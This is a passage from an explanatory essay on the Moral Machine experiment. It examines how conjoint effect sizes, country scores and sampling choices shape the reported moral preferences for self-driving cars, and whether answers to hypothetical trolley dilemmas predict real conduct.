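*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects as numbers. The last column below converts each one into a share of decisions. This works because the two levels were always in opposing groups and the visitor spared exactly one group, so the two shares add up to 100%. The shares are approximate because of the weighting.

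| Attribute | Preference | AMCE | Approximate share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Legality | Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitness | Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
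| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

An AMCE of 0.49 is the gap between two survival rates, 74.5% for the younger group and 25.5% for the older one. It is easily misread as the share of people who favour the young.

The estimates are based on 35.2 million decisions, and the standard error for age is only 0.0008. Chance can therefore explain almost none of the differences in the table, except perhaps the one between legality and status, whose estimates are equal to two decimal places. But the size of the sample does not help us interpret the estimates.

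An attribute can also matter to people even when its effect is small. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers often take an AMCE close to zero to mean that an attribute is unimportant, when it shows only that the attribute has little effect on average. The 0.06 for staying on course could come from visitors who barely thought about swerving, or from 53% of visitors insisting on staying on course in every dilemma and 47% insisting on swerving.

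### How the choice of pairs changes the effect

Suppose participants judge 1,000 dilemmas, each between a young group and an old one, and spare the young in 750. The AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

Now suppose another team asks the same people about a different set of 1,000 dilemmas. Half still set a young group against an old one, but the rest have two young groups or two old groups. As before, participants spare exactly one group each time.

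| Pair | Dilemmas | Young groups spared | Old groups spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young v old | 500 | 375 of 500 | 125 of 500 |
| Young v young | 250 | 250 of 500 | none shown |
| Old v old | 250 | none shown | 250 of 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 625 of 1,000 | 375 of 1,000 |

The AMCE is now 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25, half its previous value, although nobody has changed their mind and 75% still spare the young whenever they have the choice.

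The two teams' AMCEs can differ without either team having made a mistake. When young always faces old, changing one group from old to young also changes the opposing group from young to old, so the AMCE measures the combined effect of both changes. In the mixed design, the opposing group is equally likely to be young or old whatever the first group's age, so the AMCE measures only the effect of changing the first group. Many conjoint experiments in political science draw the two profiles independently, as in the mixed design. Comparing one of their AMCEs with the Moral Machine's 0.49 therefore can't show that age matters more to people than, say, a candidate's religion.

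Awad and colleagues describe the same problem in their supplement. The site's designers had recently added a small proportion of dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, for every character attribute except number. Awad and colleagues left these dilemmas out of their main results. They expected that including them, with equal weight, would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender. They also expected the effects of intervention, relation to the car and legality to rise, and the effect of number to stay the same.

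Applying those changes to the published figures gives 0.29 for species, about 0.25 for age and 0.18 for status. Number would stay at 0.51, and legality would be at least 0.35. Obeying a traffic signal would then appear to matter more than being young or being human rather than a pet.

Awad and colleagues left the dilemmas out because including them would make the comparison between the nine attributes unfair. That is reasonable, since the published figures at least all follow the same rule, comparing opposite levels of each attribute. But the ranking of the attributes depends on that rule, and anyone who cites the ranking should mention it.

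Some researchers report marginal means instead of AMCEs. A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that participants choose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports marginal means in its main text for a conjoint study of AI regulation, in which 14,239 people each judged nine pairs of proposals. Marginal means are easier to read because they don't require a baseline level for comparison, but they still depend on how profiles are paired. In the example above, the marginal mean for young groups falls from 0.75 to 0.625 when the other team adds its dilemmas.

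### The single figure for number

The number of characters poses an extra difficulty because one group can have one, two, three or four more than the other. Awad and colleagues plotted a separate effect for each of these differences and reported that the effect of two extra characters overlaps with the overall figure of 0.51. The overall figure averages the four effects, so it depends on how often each difference occurs.

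Suppose the effects were 0.42 for one extra character, 0.51 for two, 0.55 for three and 0.57 for four. These figures are invented, but they fit the published average. If each number of extras is equally common, as the counts in the article indicate, the average is

(0.42 + 0.51 + 0.55 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.51

With the mix that the supplement's sampling procedure implies, it is

0.52 × 0.42 + 0.27 × 0.51 + 0.15 × 0.55 + 0.06 × 0.57 = 0.47

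Number would then rank just below age instead of just above it. The published gap between the two is only 0.02, so any claim that the public puts number ahead of age depends on a choice about sampling.

The other eight attributes have two levels in the analysis, so their averages are simpler. The measured effect of age might well have been larger if the site had shown just children and pensioners, without the adults in between.

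### Can the nine effects be compared?

Awad and colleagues write that the nine effects "can be also meaningfully compared to each other". This is true in one sense, because all nine are changes in the same probability, measured on the same website with largely the same visitors. The table therefore shows which attribute best predicted a visitor's choice in these dilemmas.

The claim fails if "compared" means that a larger effect shows a deeper moral concern, partly because the levels are not equally far apart. For status, the analysis compares homeless people with executives, nearly the widest contrast the icons allow. For number, it compares a group with the same group plus a few more members. Replacing the executives with office workers might shrink the effect of status, and adding 50 people to a group instead of two might increase the effect of number. The step from homeless person to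 executive and the step from two people to three can't be measured in a common unit.

The attributes also differed in how much else could influence a visitor's choice. In an age dilemma, both groups have the same number of people and the same genders, so little besides age and the situation can affect the choice. The analysis of intervention, however, uses all the dilemmas, and in nearly all of them the two groups also differ in age, number, species or some other way.

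A visitor might always spare the younger group and, when the ages are equal, always keep the car on course. If every dilemma sets young against old, her choices don't depend on whether the car must swerve, and her AMCE for intervention is zero. If half the dilemmas have groups of the same age, she stays on course in all of those and in about half of the others. Overall, she stays on course about 75% of the time and swerves about 25%, so her AMCE is about 0.50. This is presumably why Awad and colleagues expected the three situational effects to rise once they added dilemmas with similar groups.

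Their data on individual characters show how much competing attributes matter. A lone girl's advantage over a lone adult was only 15 percentage points in the completely random dilemmas, compared with 49 points for youth in the age dilemmas. This is partly because the age dilemmas changed both groups at once and sometimes involved elderly people. But a lone girl in a random dilemma may also be set against five people, and many visitors who would spare her over one adult would not spare her over five.

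Effects can also differ because some attributes are easier to see than others. Visitors could click a button to read a description of the characters, and the effects were larger among those who did. Awad and colleagues infer that their main estimates may be too low. The visitors who clicked may instead have been more careful. Still, a weak effect for fitness could partly reflect icons that people found hard to tell apart, especially on a phone.

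### Two elderly people or one child

Visitors had to choose between number and age only in the random dilemmas. The data therefore do not support the conclusion that visitors would find it hard to choose between saving one more person and saving a younger one, even though number and age have almost the same AMCE.

Two imaginary towns show how much this leaves open. Everyone in Agetown looks at age first and uses the number of lives only to break ties. Everyone in Numbertown does the reverse. In both towns, people follow their rule in half of all dilemmas and click at random in the rest.

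| | Agetown | Numbertown |
|---|---|---|
| AMCE for age, with equal numbers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AMCE for number, with matched groups | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare two elderly people over one child | 25% | 75% |

The Moral Machine's published effects of 0.49 and 0.51 fit both towns about equally well, but a manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to program its cars in opposite ways for the two towns.

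The roughly 3 million decisions from random dilemmas contain some evidence on this point. If the software gave every group size and every character the same chance, about one random dilemma in 12,500 would have set exactly two elderly people against one boy or girl, or about 240 decisions in total. These dilemmas would have differed in other ways, since the child would have been a passenger in some, a jaywalker in others, and in the path of the car in about half. Had they been otherwise alike, 240 decisions would have been enough to estimate the share of people who spared the child to within about six percentage points.

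### Estimating an exchange rate

An exchange rate between attributes is the amount of one that makes up for a given amount of the other, such as the number of elderly people participants treat as equivalent to one child. An AMCE cannot provide this rate, so researchers need a model of how people combine the attributes. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) examines a model that Kim and colleagues fitted to Moral Machine data. The model calculates each outcome's utility as a weighted sum of its features, then uses a logistic curve to convert the difference between two utilities into a probability.

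A small version needs only two weights. Let v(child) be the value of sparing a child and v(elderly) the value of sparing an elderly person. The value V of a group is the sum for its members, and

P(spare A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V(A) − V(B)))

If 75% of participants spare one child over one elderly person, the odds are three to one, so

v(child) − v(elderly) = ln 3 = 1.10

If 75% also spare two elderly people over one, the extra person accounts for the whole difference:

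v(elderly) = ln 3 = 1.10

Therefore v(child) is 2.20, twice v(elderly). The exchange rate is two elderly people to one child, so the model predicts that participants would split evenly when choosing between them. In the team's original dilemma, with three elderly people and one child, it predicts that 75% would spare the three, ignoring any reluctance to swerve.

This looks like the answer the team has been seeking, but it depends on the assumption that values add up. Ryazanov and colleagues found that people often respond to the ratio between two groups instead. An alternative model could therefore use the logarithm of the group's size, plus a bonus if its members are children:

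V = b × ln(number of people) + g × (1 if they are children, 0 if elderly)

The same two results give b = 1.58 and g = 1.10. Both models fit the data perfectly, and in both, two elderly people balance one child, but the models differ on almost everything else.

| Dilemma | Values add up | Ratio matters |
|---|---|---|
| Spare 3 elderly people over 1 child | 75% | 66% |
| Spare 5 elderly people over 4 | 75% | 59% |
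| Spare 5 children over 5 elderly people | 99.6% | 75% |

If 90% had spared the child over one elderly person, instead of 75%, the exchange rate would be three elderly people to one child if values add up, and four to one if the ratio matters.

Researchers could test the models on the Moral Machine's public data. Its age dilemmas had between one and five people on each side, so if the values of individual lives add together, the preference for the younger group should become much stronger as the groups grow. The number dilemmas offer a similar test. If people respond to the ratio, one extra person should count for less in a choice between four and five people than in a choice between one and two.

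Both models also assume that a person's weights stay the same across dilemmas and that their choices are equally consistent for every attribute. If participants are less consistent about number than about age, the models will overstate how many elderly people they value as much as one child.

The small model also assumes that everyone has the same weights, which would give a misleading average for Agetown and Numbertown combined. Kim and colleagues allowed individuals to differ, but assumed that their weights follow a normal distribution around their group's average. Sivill doubts that moral views are distributed this way. Many people may give age no weight at all while a few decide by age alone, and a normal distribution would describe that pattern badly.

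Sivill fitted the model to a different dataset, in which 201 people drove a virtual car towards obstacles such as a boy or an old man and had to choose a lane. The model predicted 82% of their decisions. This shows that such weights can predict many of people's decisions, but it does not confirm any particular exchange rate. A model can score well by getting the easy choices right, such as one man against several, and still be wrong about the close choices that determine the rate.

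The team would do better to measure the exchange rate directly. It could ask participants to choose between saving one child and saving one, two, three, five or ten elderly people, with the child in the car's path half the time, and look for the number at which participants split evenly. Repeating this with five children would show whether the rate holds for larger groups. Some participants may spare the child however many elderly people would die. They have no exchange rate, and the team should report how many there are before averaging the rest.

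### Scores for countries

People who compare countries often meet the Moral Machine's results in another form. The project's website shows each country's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1, using what statisticians call min-max rescaling:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

The country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, used these scores as a benchmark for language models and traced how the website produced them. Of the 117 countries the website ranks, Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more characters. Japanese visitors still spared the larger group about 69% of the time, based on Japan's AMCE of 0.374.

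Ng and Kasneci explain this correctly but wrongly call a score of 0.50 the median across countries. It is the midpoint between the lowest and highest countries, which can be far from the median. Suppose five countries have AMCEs of 0.37, 0.53, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57. The median country, at 0.55, scores 0.90, and no country scores near 0.50. The error does not affect their main test, which uses only the order of the countries, but it could mislead a reader who sees Mexico's score of 0.53 for sparing more characters into thinking that Mexico is typical.

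The scores also depend on which countries are included. Ng and Kasneci could not reproduce the website's age scores from the full dataset of 130 countries, and some were off by as much as 0.12. The mismatch almost vanished when they removed Guernsey and Réunion, the two places with the strongest preference for the young. Including these two small territories can therefore shift the score of every other country except the lowest.

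Stretching the scale makes differences look larger than they are. On age, the United States scores 0.63 and China only 0.10. Ng and Kasneci's figures imply that the lowest country had an AMCE of about 0.32 and the highest in the website's list had 0.585, so the whole scale spans about 0.27. Converted back, the two countries' averages still differ, but only by about seven percentage points, with roughly 74% of decisions favouring the younger group in the United States and 67% in China.

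The same caution applies to the article itself. To sort countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, Awad and colleagues restated each effect as standard deviations above or below the average country. Their finding that the preference for the young is much less pronounced in the Eastern cluster, which includes China and Japan, therefore means that it is weaker relative to other countries. Visitors from every country in the dataset still favoured the young on average.

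### Majorities and averages

Even a correctly calculated AMCE may not describe what most people want. Political scientists have argued about this since Hainmueller and colleagues introduced the measure in 2014. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) observe that researchers often read AMCEs as majority preferences, but show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent answers rationally.

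Such a reversal could occur in an experiment where every dilemma sets women against men and each side has one or two people at random, so the numbers are equal half the time. Sixty per cent of participants spare the larger group and favour women only when the numbers are equal. The other 40% always spare the men.

The majority spares the women in all the dilemmas with equal numbers and in half of the rest, which comes to 75%. The minority never spares them. Overall, the women survive in

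0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 0% = 45%

of dilemmas, and the AMCE for being a woman is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. A newspaper would report that the public prefers to save men, although 60% of participants would save women if everything else were equal. The minority has more influence on the result because its members let gender override number.

Bansak, Hainmueller and two colleagues defended the measure in a reply, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, arguing that the AMCE combines individual preferences in a meaningful way. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, the AMCE measures how changing an attribute affects a candidate's expected share of the vote. This holds however strong or varied voters' preferences are. In the example, women would get 45% of the "votes", which a party choosing a candidate would want to know.

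The two sides are largely answering different questions. Abramson and colleagues are right that the sign of an AMCE does not show what most people prefer, other things being equal, and Bansak and colleagues are right that it predicts an average over many contests. If a car manufacturer needs a rule for crashes in which the groups differ only in age, it should look at dilemmas with only that difference and count how many people favour each side. If it wants to know how often the public would agree with a car across a wide range of crashes, an average over that range is more useful.

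The Moral Machine's character attributes are less prone to this kind of reversal than most conjoint results. For example, its gender dilemmas put equal numbers of people on each side, so a concern for number could not mask a preference for women, though traffic signals and swerving could still interfere. The three situational effects lack this safeguard, and the effect for staying on course is so small (0.06) that a majority could prefer swerving.

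Visitors could play as many sessions as they liked, so the average also gives more weight to those who played more. About 70% of those who gave their gender were men. Awad and colleagues found similar effects when they used only each person's first complete session. They also reweighted the American data to match the census on age, gender, income and education, and only the weak preference for pedestrians changed much. Reweighting assumes, however, that the young women who visited the site, for example, think like young women who did not.

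### Which crashes to average over

An AMCE also averages over situations, and researchers usually give every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, argue that researchers should instead use a distribution of attributes that resembles the real world. Otherwise, unusual combinations can have as much influence on the result as common ones.

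The difference matters when one attribute changes the effect of another. Suppose the AMCE for youth is 0.60 when both groups cross legally and 0.20 when the younger group is jaywalking. If the two situations are equally common in the experiment, the overall effect is 0.40. If young pedestrians jaywalk in only one real crash in ten, the figure that applies to the road is

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56

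Awad and colleagues faced a version of this problem because the site showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than dilemmas with them. They concede that these proportions are unrealistic, and they corrected for them by giving each type of signal equal weight. This makes the estimates easier to interpret, but equal weights are no more realistic than the original ones.

A political scientist can look up how many candidates are women or have served in the army, but nobody has a comparable list of crashes in which a car must choose whom to kill. Awad and colleagues call the frequency of such dilemmas "extremely hard to estimate". The team could instead recalculate its effects under several plausible mixes of dilemmas, such as those on city streets with many pedestrians and country roads with few. If youth has an effect of about 0.5 under all of them, the mix hardly matters. If the effect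 ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, the team should give the manufacturer each figure along with the situations it applies to.

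## Whether answers to dilemmas predict conduct

The team can now tell the manufacturer how much each attribute counted in participants' choices. The manufacturer may take this as a description of people's moral outlook, for instance that the public is "utilitarian" about crashes. It may also take it as a forecast of what people would do in real danger. These are separate claims, because someone might sacrifice one person to save five, both in a survey and on the road, without any general commitment to the greater good.

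### What a "utilitarian" answer shows

*Sidetracked by trolleys* (Kahane, 2015) argues that sacrificial dilemmas tell us little or nothing about utilitarian thinking. Utilitarianism requires people always to maximize total welfare and to count everyone's welfare equally, whether family or distant strangers. Few people accept either demand. But ordinary morality also holds that saving many lives is better than saving a few, and it allows exceptions to most of its rules. Most people think lying is wrong but would lie to prevent a murder, and that doesn't make them utilitarians. Kahane thinks people who would divert the trolley are weighing ordinary moral reasons in much the same way.

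A utilitarian rejects every rule that stands in the way of the best outcome. Kahane cites evidence that people who set aside the rule against harm in these dilemmas are no more likely than others to set aside different rules, such as the one against lying. Ordinary people are also more willing to endorse a sacrifice when they would benefit from it, which is hard to reconcile with impartial concern. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) drew the same conclusion from a series of experiments.

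Some of the trouble comes from the dilemmas. Greene's original set included a story about murdering an annoying architect, and researchers counted approval of the murder as a "utilitarian" answer. Later studies often kept only dilemmas that divided participants, which removed the architect story. This rule also removes the case of a surgeon who kills one person for his organs. Nearly everyone rejects that killing, yet the case separates utilitarians from other people better than most dilemmas do.

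The psychologist Paul Conway replied to this kind of criticism in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*. He agrees that answering a dilemma a certain way doesn't commit a person to a philosophical theory, but thinks the answer can still reveal the psychological processes behind it. People who choose an apartment over a house are not committed to "apartmentness", but a researcher can still learn how they weighed cost, size and how much they liked each home.

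Conway's best evidence comes from process dissociation and a related model, which estimate concern for outcomes separately from reluctance to harm. In these studies, people with antisocial traits such as psychopathy were much less reluctant to harm and somewhat less concerned about outcomes. People for whom being moral was very important scored high on both. Most of these patterns disappeared when researchers looked only at standard dilemmas, because someone torn between two strong concerns and someone with neither may give the same answer.

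Kahane, commenting on Conway's essay, asks what the supposed reasoning process does. Working out that five is more than one takes little effort. If the effort goes into overriding a strong feeling, a selfish person might need the same effort to walk away from the scene of a train wreck. Kahane and Conway agree that willingness to push a stranger off a bridge is weak evidence of willingness to give up one's own income for strangers.

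Quinlan and Cohen (2025) doubt that researchers can infer the process behind an answer from the answer itself (*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*). If half of a sample diverts the trolley, half may be reasoning about consequences and half following a rule, or everybody may be guessing. Process dissociation has a similar weakness, because its formulas treat every departure from the expected answer as a sign that the process was absent, when the person may have made a mistake.

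This criticism weakens claims that the mind has two distinct systems more than it weakens Conway's comparisons between groups of people, which still need an explanation. The team can avoid the dispute by reporting that participants favoured the larger group, without calling them utilitarian.

### A choice about real mice

Answers to hypothetical dilemmas can fail to predict conduct in two ways. The percentage who act may change when the choice is real, or the people who act may not be the ones who said they would. The first error matters more to a manufacturer interested in the public as a whole, and the second to a psychologist who uses dilemmas to compare individuals.

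Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested both students' answers to hypothetical dilemmas and their conduct in one presented as real. They gave 208 Belgian students ten hypothetical dilemmas and several personality questionnaires online. One to two weeks later, 192 of them completed an individual laboratory session, where each saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock.

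Another 83 students from the same population only read a description of this situation, directly after the ten dilemmas, and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 34% said they would not press it to spare the five mice. In the laboratory, only 16% did not press it.

Students who had rated sacrifices as more appropriate in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14). Among the students who faced real mice, the association was weaker and not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35). But students with a stronger preference for sacrifice pressed the button faster, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

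Bostyn and colleagues conclude that answers to the dilemmas do not predict the real choice, but their data are too weak to establish this. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the odds ratio in the real choice, which includes the odds ratio of 2.14 from the hypothetical one. The difference between the two could easily be chance (p is about 0.36). Only about 31 students left the five mice to be shocked, so there was little variation to predict. The researchers calculated that a sample of about this size, with such an uneven split, would miss a small effect around one time in four.

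The reported Bayes factor of 5.61 means that the data were 5.61 times as probable under no association as under the specified alternative. That alternative assigned about 39% probability to odds ratios above 12 or below one-twelfth, so the comparison would tend to favor no association even if there were a modest one of the kind one might expect.

The difference between 34% and 16% is statistically significant, but the two groups differed in more than whether the mice were real. One group answered straight after ten other dilemmas, while the other came to a laboratory on a later day and had 20 seconds to act with an experimenter in the room. The laboratory group may also have suspected a trick. During the debriefing, they reported having been 55% sure, on average, that no shocks would follow, though hindsight may have raised that figure because the debriefing also revealed the deception. Still,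 most reported strong discomfort, and accounting for their suspicion did not change the results.

Several psychologists published objections. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out that they had already compared hypothetical and real trolley problems, and questioned whether mice can stand in for people. Bostyn and colleagues had argued that people treat animals much as they treat humans outside their own group, and that empathy for mice did not alter any of their findings. This gives some support for using mice, but it doesn't show that the students would have shocked a person as readily.

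Dillon Plunkett and Joshua Greene, whom Quinlan and Cohen quote, focused on the questionnaire. In most trolley research, participants judge only the proposed sacrifice, so they already weigh it against doing nothing when they answer. Bostyn and colleagues asked for separate ratings of the sacrifice and the refusal. A student could therefore rate the sacrifice as fairly appropriate and still consider the refusal better, so the sacrifice rating might poorly predict which one the student would choose.

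Bialek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended the study of moral intuitions even where those intuitions do not match conduct. Hardly anyone will face a real trolley dilemma, but people constantly judge the choices of others and decide whom to trust partly on that basis. The point applies well to self-driving cars, since most people will never program one but many will have an opinion about what it did.

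Quinlan and Cohen offer a simple explanation for the higher rate of pressing. Perhaps people valued five mice over one equally in both conditions, but needed less of an advantage before they would act when the mice were real. Psychologists call this a change in response bias. In a logistic model like the one the team fitted earlier, it amounts to adding a constant b to the difference in value:

P(press) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V + b))

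Increasing b by about 1.0, with V unchanged, would raise the percentage from 66% to 84%. If this explanation is right, hypothetical choices could give the correct weight for number but the wrong percentage of people who would act. However, a greater concern for number would also raise the percentage, and an experiment that only compares five mice with one cannot distinguish the two explanations. Repeating it with two against one and ten against one would help distinguish them.

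### Real consequences for people

The earlier paper *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) studied harm for personal gain by letting participants keep more money if another person received more electric shocks. To make the arrangement believable, the researchers had participants meet the other person, see the room where the shocks would take place and feel a sample shock. Participants were more willing to harm someone for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. Real stakes also increased willingness to cause harm in the mouse experiment, although there the harm benefited the larger group rather than the person acting.

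Bostyn and other colleagues then replaced the mice with people in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. The shocks were real but safe. Bostyn explains in an essay on the experiment, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, that participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. To redirect the shock, they had to walk up to the third person and press a button on their shoulder.

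This time the hypothetical answers did predict real choices. The published abstract describes the prediction as moderate, whereas Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest". Either way, the experiment contradicts the strongest reading of the mouse study, that hypothetical answers predict nothing about such choices. But it does not support using a survey to forecast what a particular person will do.

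Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not predict the second. This is compatible with two-thirds repeating their choice if one option was much more popular in both rounds. For example, if 79% chose it each time, independently of their earlier choice, about a third would switch by chance.

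The numbers were the same in both rounds, but the choice meant something different in the second because somebody had already suffered. Participants also gave reasons that a count of victims leaves out. One thought the pair were better off because they had each other, and another did not want to be responsible for a victim whom fate had chosen. A study that varies only the number of victims would record some of these participants as indifferent to that number.

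Experiments can also make choices real by attaching money to them. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, drew trolley tracks with bags of money on them, each bag representing a $1 bonus for another participant. Each track held zero, one, three or five bags. Participants could let the trolley destroy the bags on the main track or divert it to destroy those on the side track. Software later selected some of the choices at random to determine which bonuses were paid. The decision-makers always kept their own dollar.

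The 301 participants had answered hypothetical life-and-death versions of the dilemmas four to five years earlier. Dickinson sorted them into five overlapping categories, such as people who always minimised the number of bonuses lost. For two of the five, people whose earlier answers had put them in the category were more likely to be in it again. Only the result for minimising losses is convincing. The other result concerns people who failed to act when acting would have saved more. Very few people made such choices, and the result is significant only with a one-tailed test, though Dickinson had planned that test in advance.

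The link lasted impressively long, but losing a dollar is not much like losing a life. The amounts were small enough that most participants just minimised the losses. About 87% did so in all six scenarios where both tracks had bonuses, but in unequal numbers. The size of the difference between the tracks also affected participants' choices, so number matters to people when something real is at stake, even a little money.

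Dark personality traits such as psychopathy had predicted the hypothetical choices of Dickinson's earlier sample, but showed little connection with the real choices. Bostyn and colleagues had found the same when the choices involved mice. Some of what researchers have learned about who accepts sacrifice may therefore apply only to hypothetical dilemmas.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, calls the evidence that hypothetical answers predict moral behaviour "rather mixed". It notes that many studies measured each person's conduct only once, and sometimes used only one dilemma too. Chance strongly affects a single choice, which makes any real connection look weaker than it is. The mouse experiment used ten dilemmas but one real choice, so only its measure of conduct has this problem.

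### Making dilemmas more realistic

Researchers who cannot put anybody at risk have tried to make hypothetical dilemmas more realistic. They distinguish three kinds of realism. A study has mundane realism if the situation resembles everyday life, experimental realism if participants find it engaging and take it seriously, and psychological realism if it triggers the same mental processes as a real situation would. The mouse experiment had low mundane realism, since nobody encounters such a machine in daily life, but the students' discomfort suggests high experimental realism.

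Bauman and colleagues, who found that students laughed at trolley problems, think these problems lack experimental, mundane and psychological realism. Psychological realism matters most for predicting conduct, but researchers can't establish it by looking at the scenario. They have to compare people's answers with real decisions.

For *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (2023), Anita Körner and Roland Deutsch based a set of dilemmas on historical events. Participants found them more realistic and less absurd than the usual dilemmas, and were more engaged. However, historical dilemmas have drawbacks for measuring how the number of people at risk affects answers. The event fixes that number, so changing it makes the dilemma fictional. Some participants may also know what happened.

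*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* responds to Bauman and colleagues' criticism by setting sacrificial dilemmas in the pandemic. This raises mundane realism, because participants had lived through the pandemic and knew that hospitals might have to ration treatment, but their answers still don't affect whether anyone lives or dies. The setting may also bring in participants' opinions about lockdowns or their government, which the researcher then has to separate from concern for the number of lives saved.

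Virtual reality makes a scene more vivid by surrounding the participant with it. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers, 26 of them empirical, and found a general tendency to save the larger number. Six of the comparisons they list show how much the medium can matter:

| Dilemma | Participants | Chose the sacrifice in virtual reality | Chose or endorsed it in text |
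|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Trolley | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

Sacrifice was more common in virtual reality than in surveys in every comparison, just as it was more common with real mice than with hypothetical ones, but the gap ranged from about 5 to 53 percentage points. Some of the gap comes from asking different questions. In three of the four footbridge comparisons, participants acted in virtual reality but gave a moral judgement in the survey. Even when both questions are in writing, people say they would do things they do not call acceptable. Physical detail seems to matter less, since in one experiment 64% sacrificed the man whether they pushed or only made a gesture.

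Many of the reviewed studies simulated driving. Participants usually minimised the number of people hit and spared the young over the old, as in the Moral Machine. One of these projects ran two studies, with 85 and 93 participants. It compared virtual reality with an ordinary screen, and a naturalistic scene with text, and neither difference mattered much. The weights may therefore transfer between media better than the footbridge results suggest.

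However, drivers do not always manage to do what they prefer. In one simulation, 32 people had two seconds to react in poor visibility. When one lane held five pedestrians and the other held one, 43% spared the five. When the other lane was empty, still only 62.5% did. The rest almost certainly did not want to hit five people when they could have steered into an empty lane. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked to the left and right less often in the critical moments. A forecast of human drivers' behavior has to include such failures, but a manufacturer would not want its cars to copy them.

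Pucci and Gagliardi discuss criticisms of virtual reality's ecological validity (how closely the setting resembles real life), its replicability and the ethical risks of distressing participants. They call for more standardised methods. Most samples are small, and the results sometimes conflict. People who were more emotionally aroused were less likely to sacrifice somebody in one trolley study and more likely to in another. The basic difficulty is that participants know the victims are pictures. Bostyn and colleagues noted in 2018 that nobody had checked whether answers in virtual reality differ from answers in text because they are closer to real conduct. The real-mouse result is encouraging because it is in the same direction as the virtual reality results, but no study in the table followed the same people into a real dilemma.

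### What country-level correlations show

"The Moral Machine experiment" did not observe conduct. Its evidence that the answers relate to anything outside the game comes mostly from comparing countries. Visitors from individualistic countries had a stronger preference for sparing more characters, and those from collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. Those from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between people of high and low status. The preference for sparing women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival were better.

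Awad and colleagues regard these patterns as good signs that their data are reliable. This fairly modest claim is reasonable, because the country averages would be unlikely to correlate with independent measures of culture and wealth if people had clicked at random or treated the site purely as a joke. The 0.49 correlation with cultural distance from the United States also supports the claim, but cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries.

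These correlations say much less about individuals. Averaging over thousands of visitors removes most of the differences between them, so a country's average can follow its culture closely while nationality reveals almost nothing about one person. Suppose country averages have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and people within each country have a standard deviation of 30. The country then explains

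5² / (5² + 30²) = 2.7%

of the variation between people. The relationship can even reverse. Visitors from richer countries may be harder on jaywalkers on average, while within every country the richer visitors are more lenient.

The pattern could also have other causes. The site's visitors chose to take part, and the kind of person who finds an online research project may differ between a rich country and a poor one. Neighbouring countries share laws, religions and languages, so 130 countries provide fewer than 130 independent pieces of evidence. Even a plausible explanation may be wrong, since tolerance of jaywalkers in poorer countries might reflect weak respect for the law or just roads with few safe crossings.

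Even a perfect correlation between dilemma answers and national wealth would not show that the answers predict conduct. To test that, researchers would need to know what people from these countries do when they can really harm or spare somebody, preferably the same people who answered the dilemmas. Researchers collected such data in the human-shock laboratory experiment, but the Moral Machine has no equivalent.

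Researchers would need separate evidence to know whether people approve of deployed vehicles. A visitor to the site judged one imaginary crash with certain deaths, but a resident judging a car on her street may care more about how often it crashes, who is liable and whether her own children cross there. Researchers could ask people to judge dilemmas, then tell them how a real vehicle is programmed and see whether they would ride in it or allow it in their town. People in a country that strongly favours sparing lawful pedestrians in the game might still refuse to allow a car programmed to hit jaywalkers instead.

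## From measured preferences to a rule for a machine

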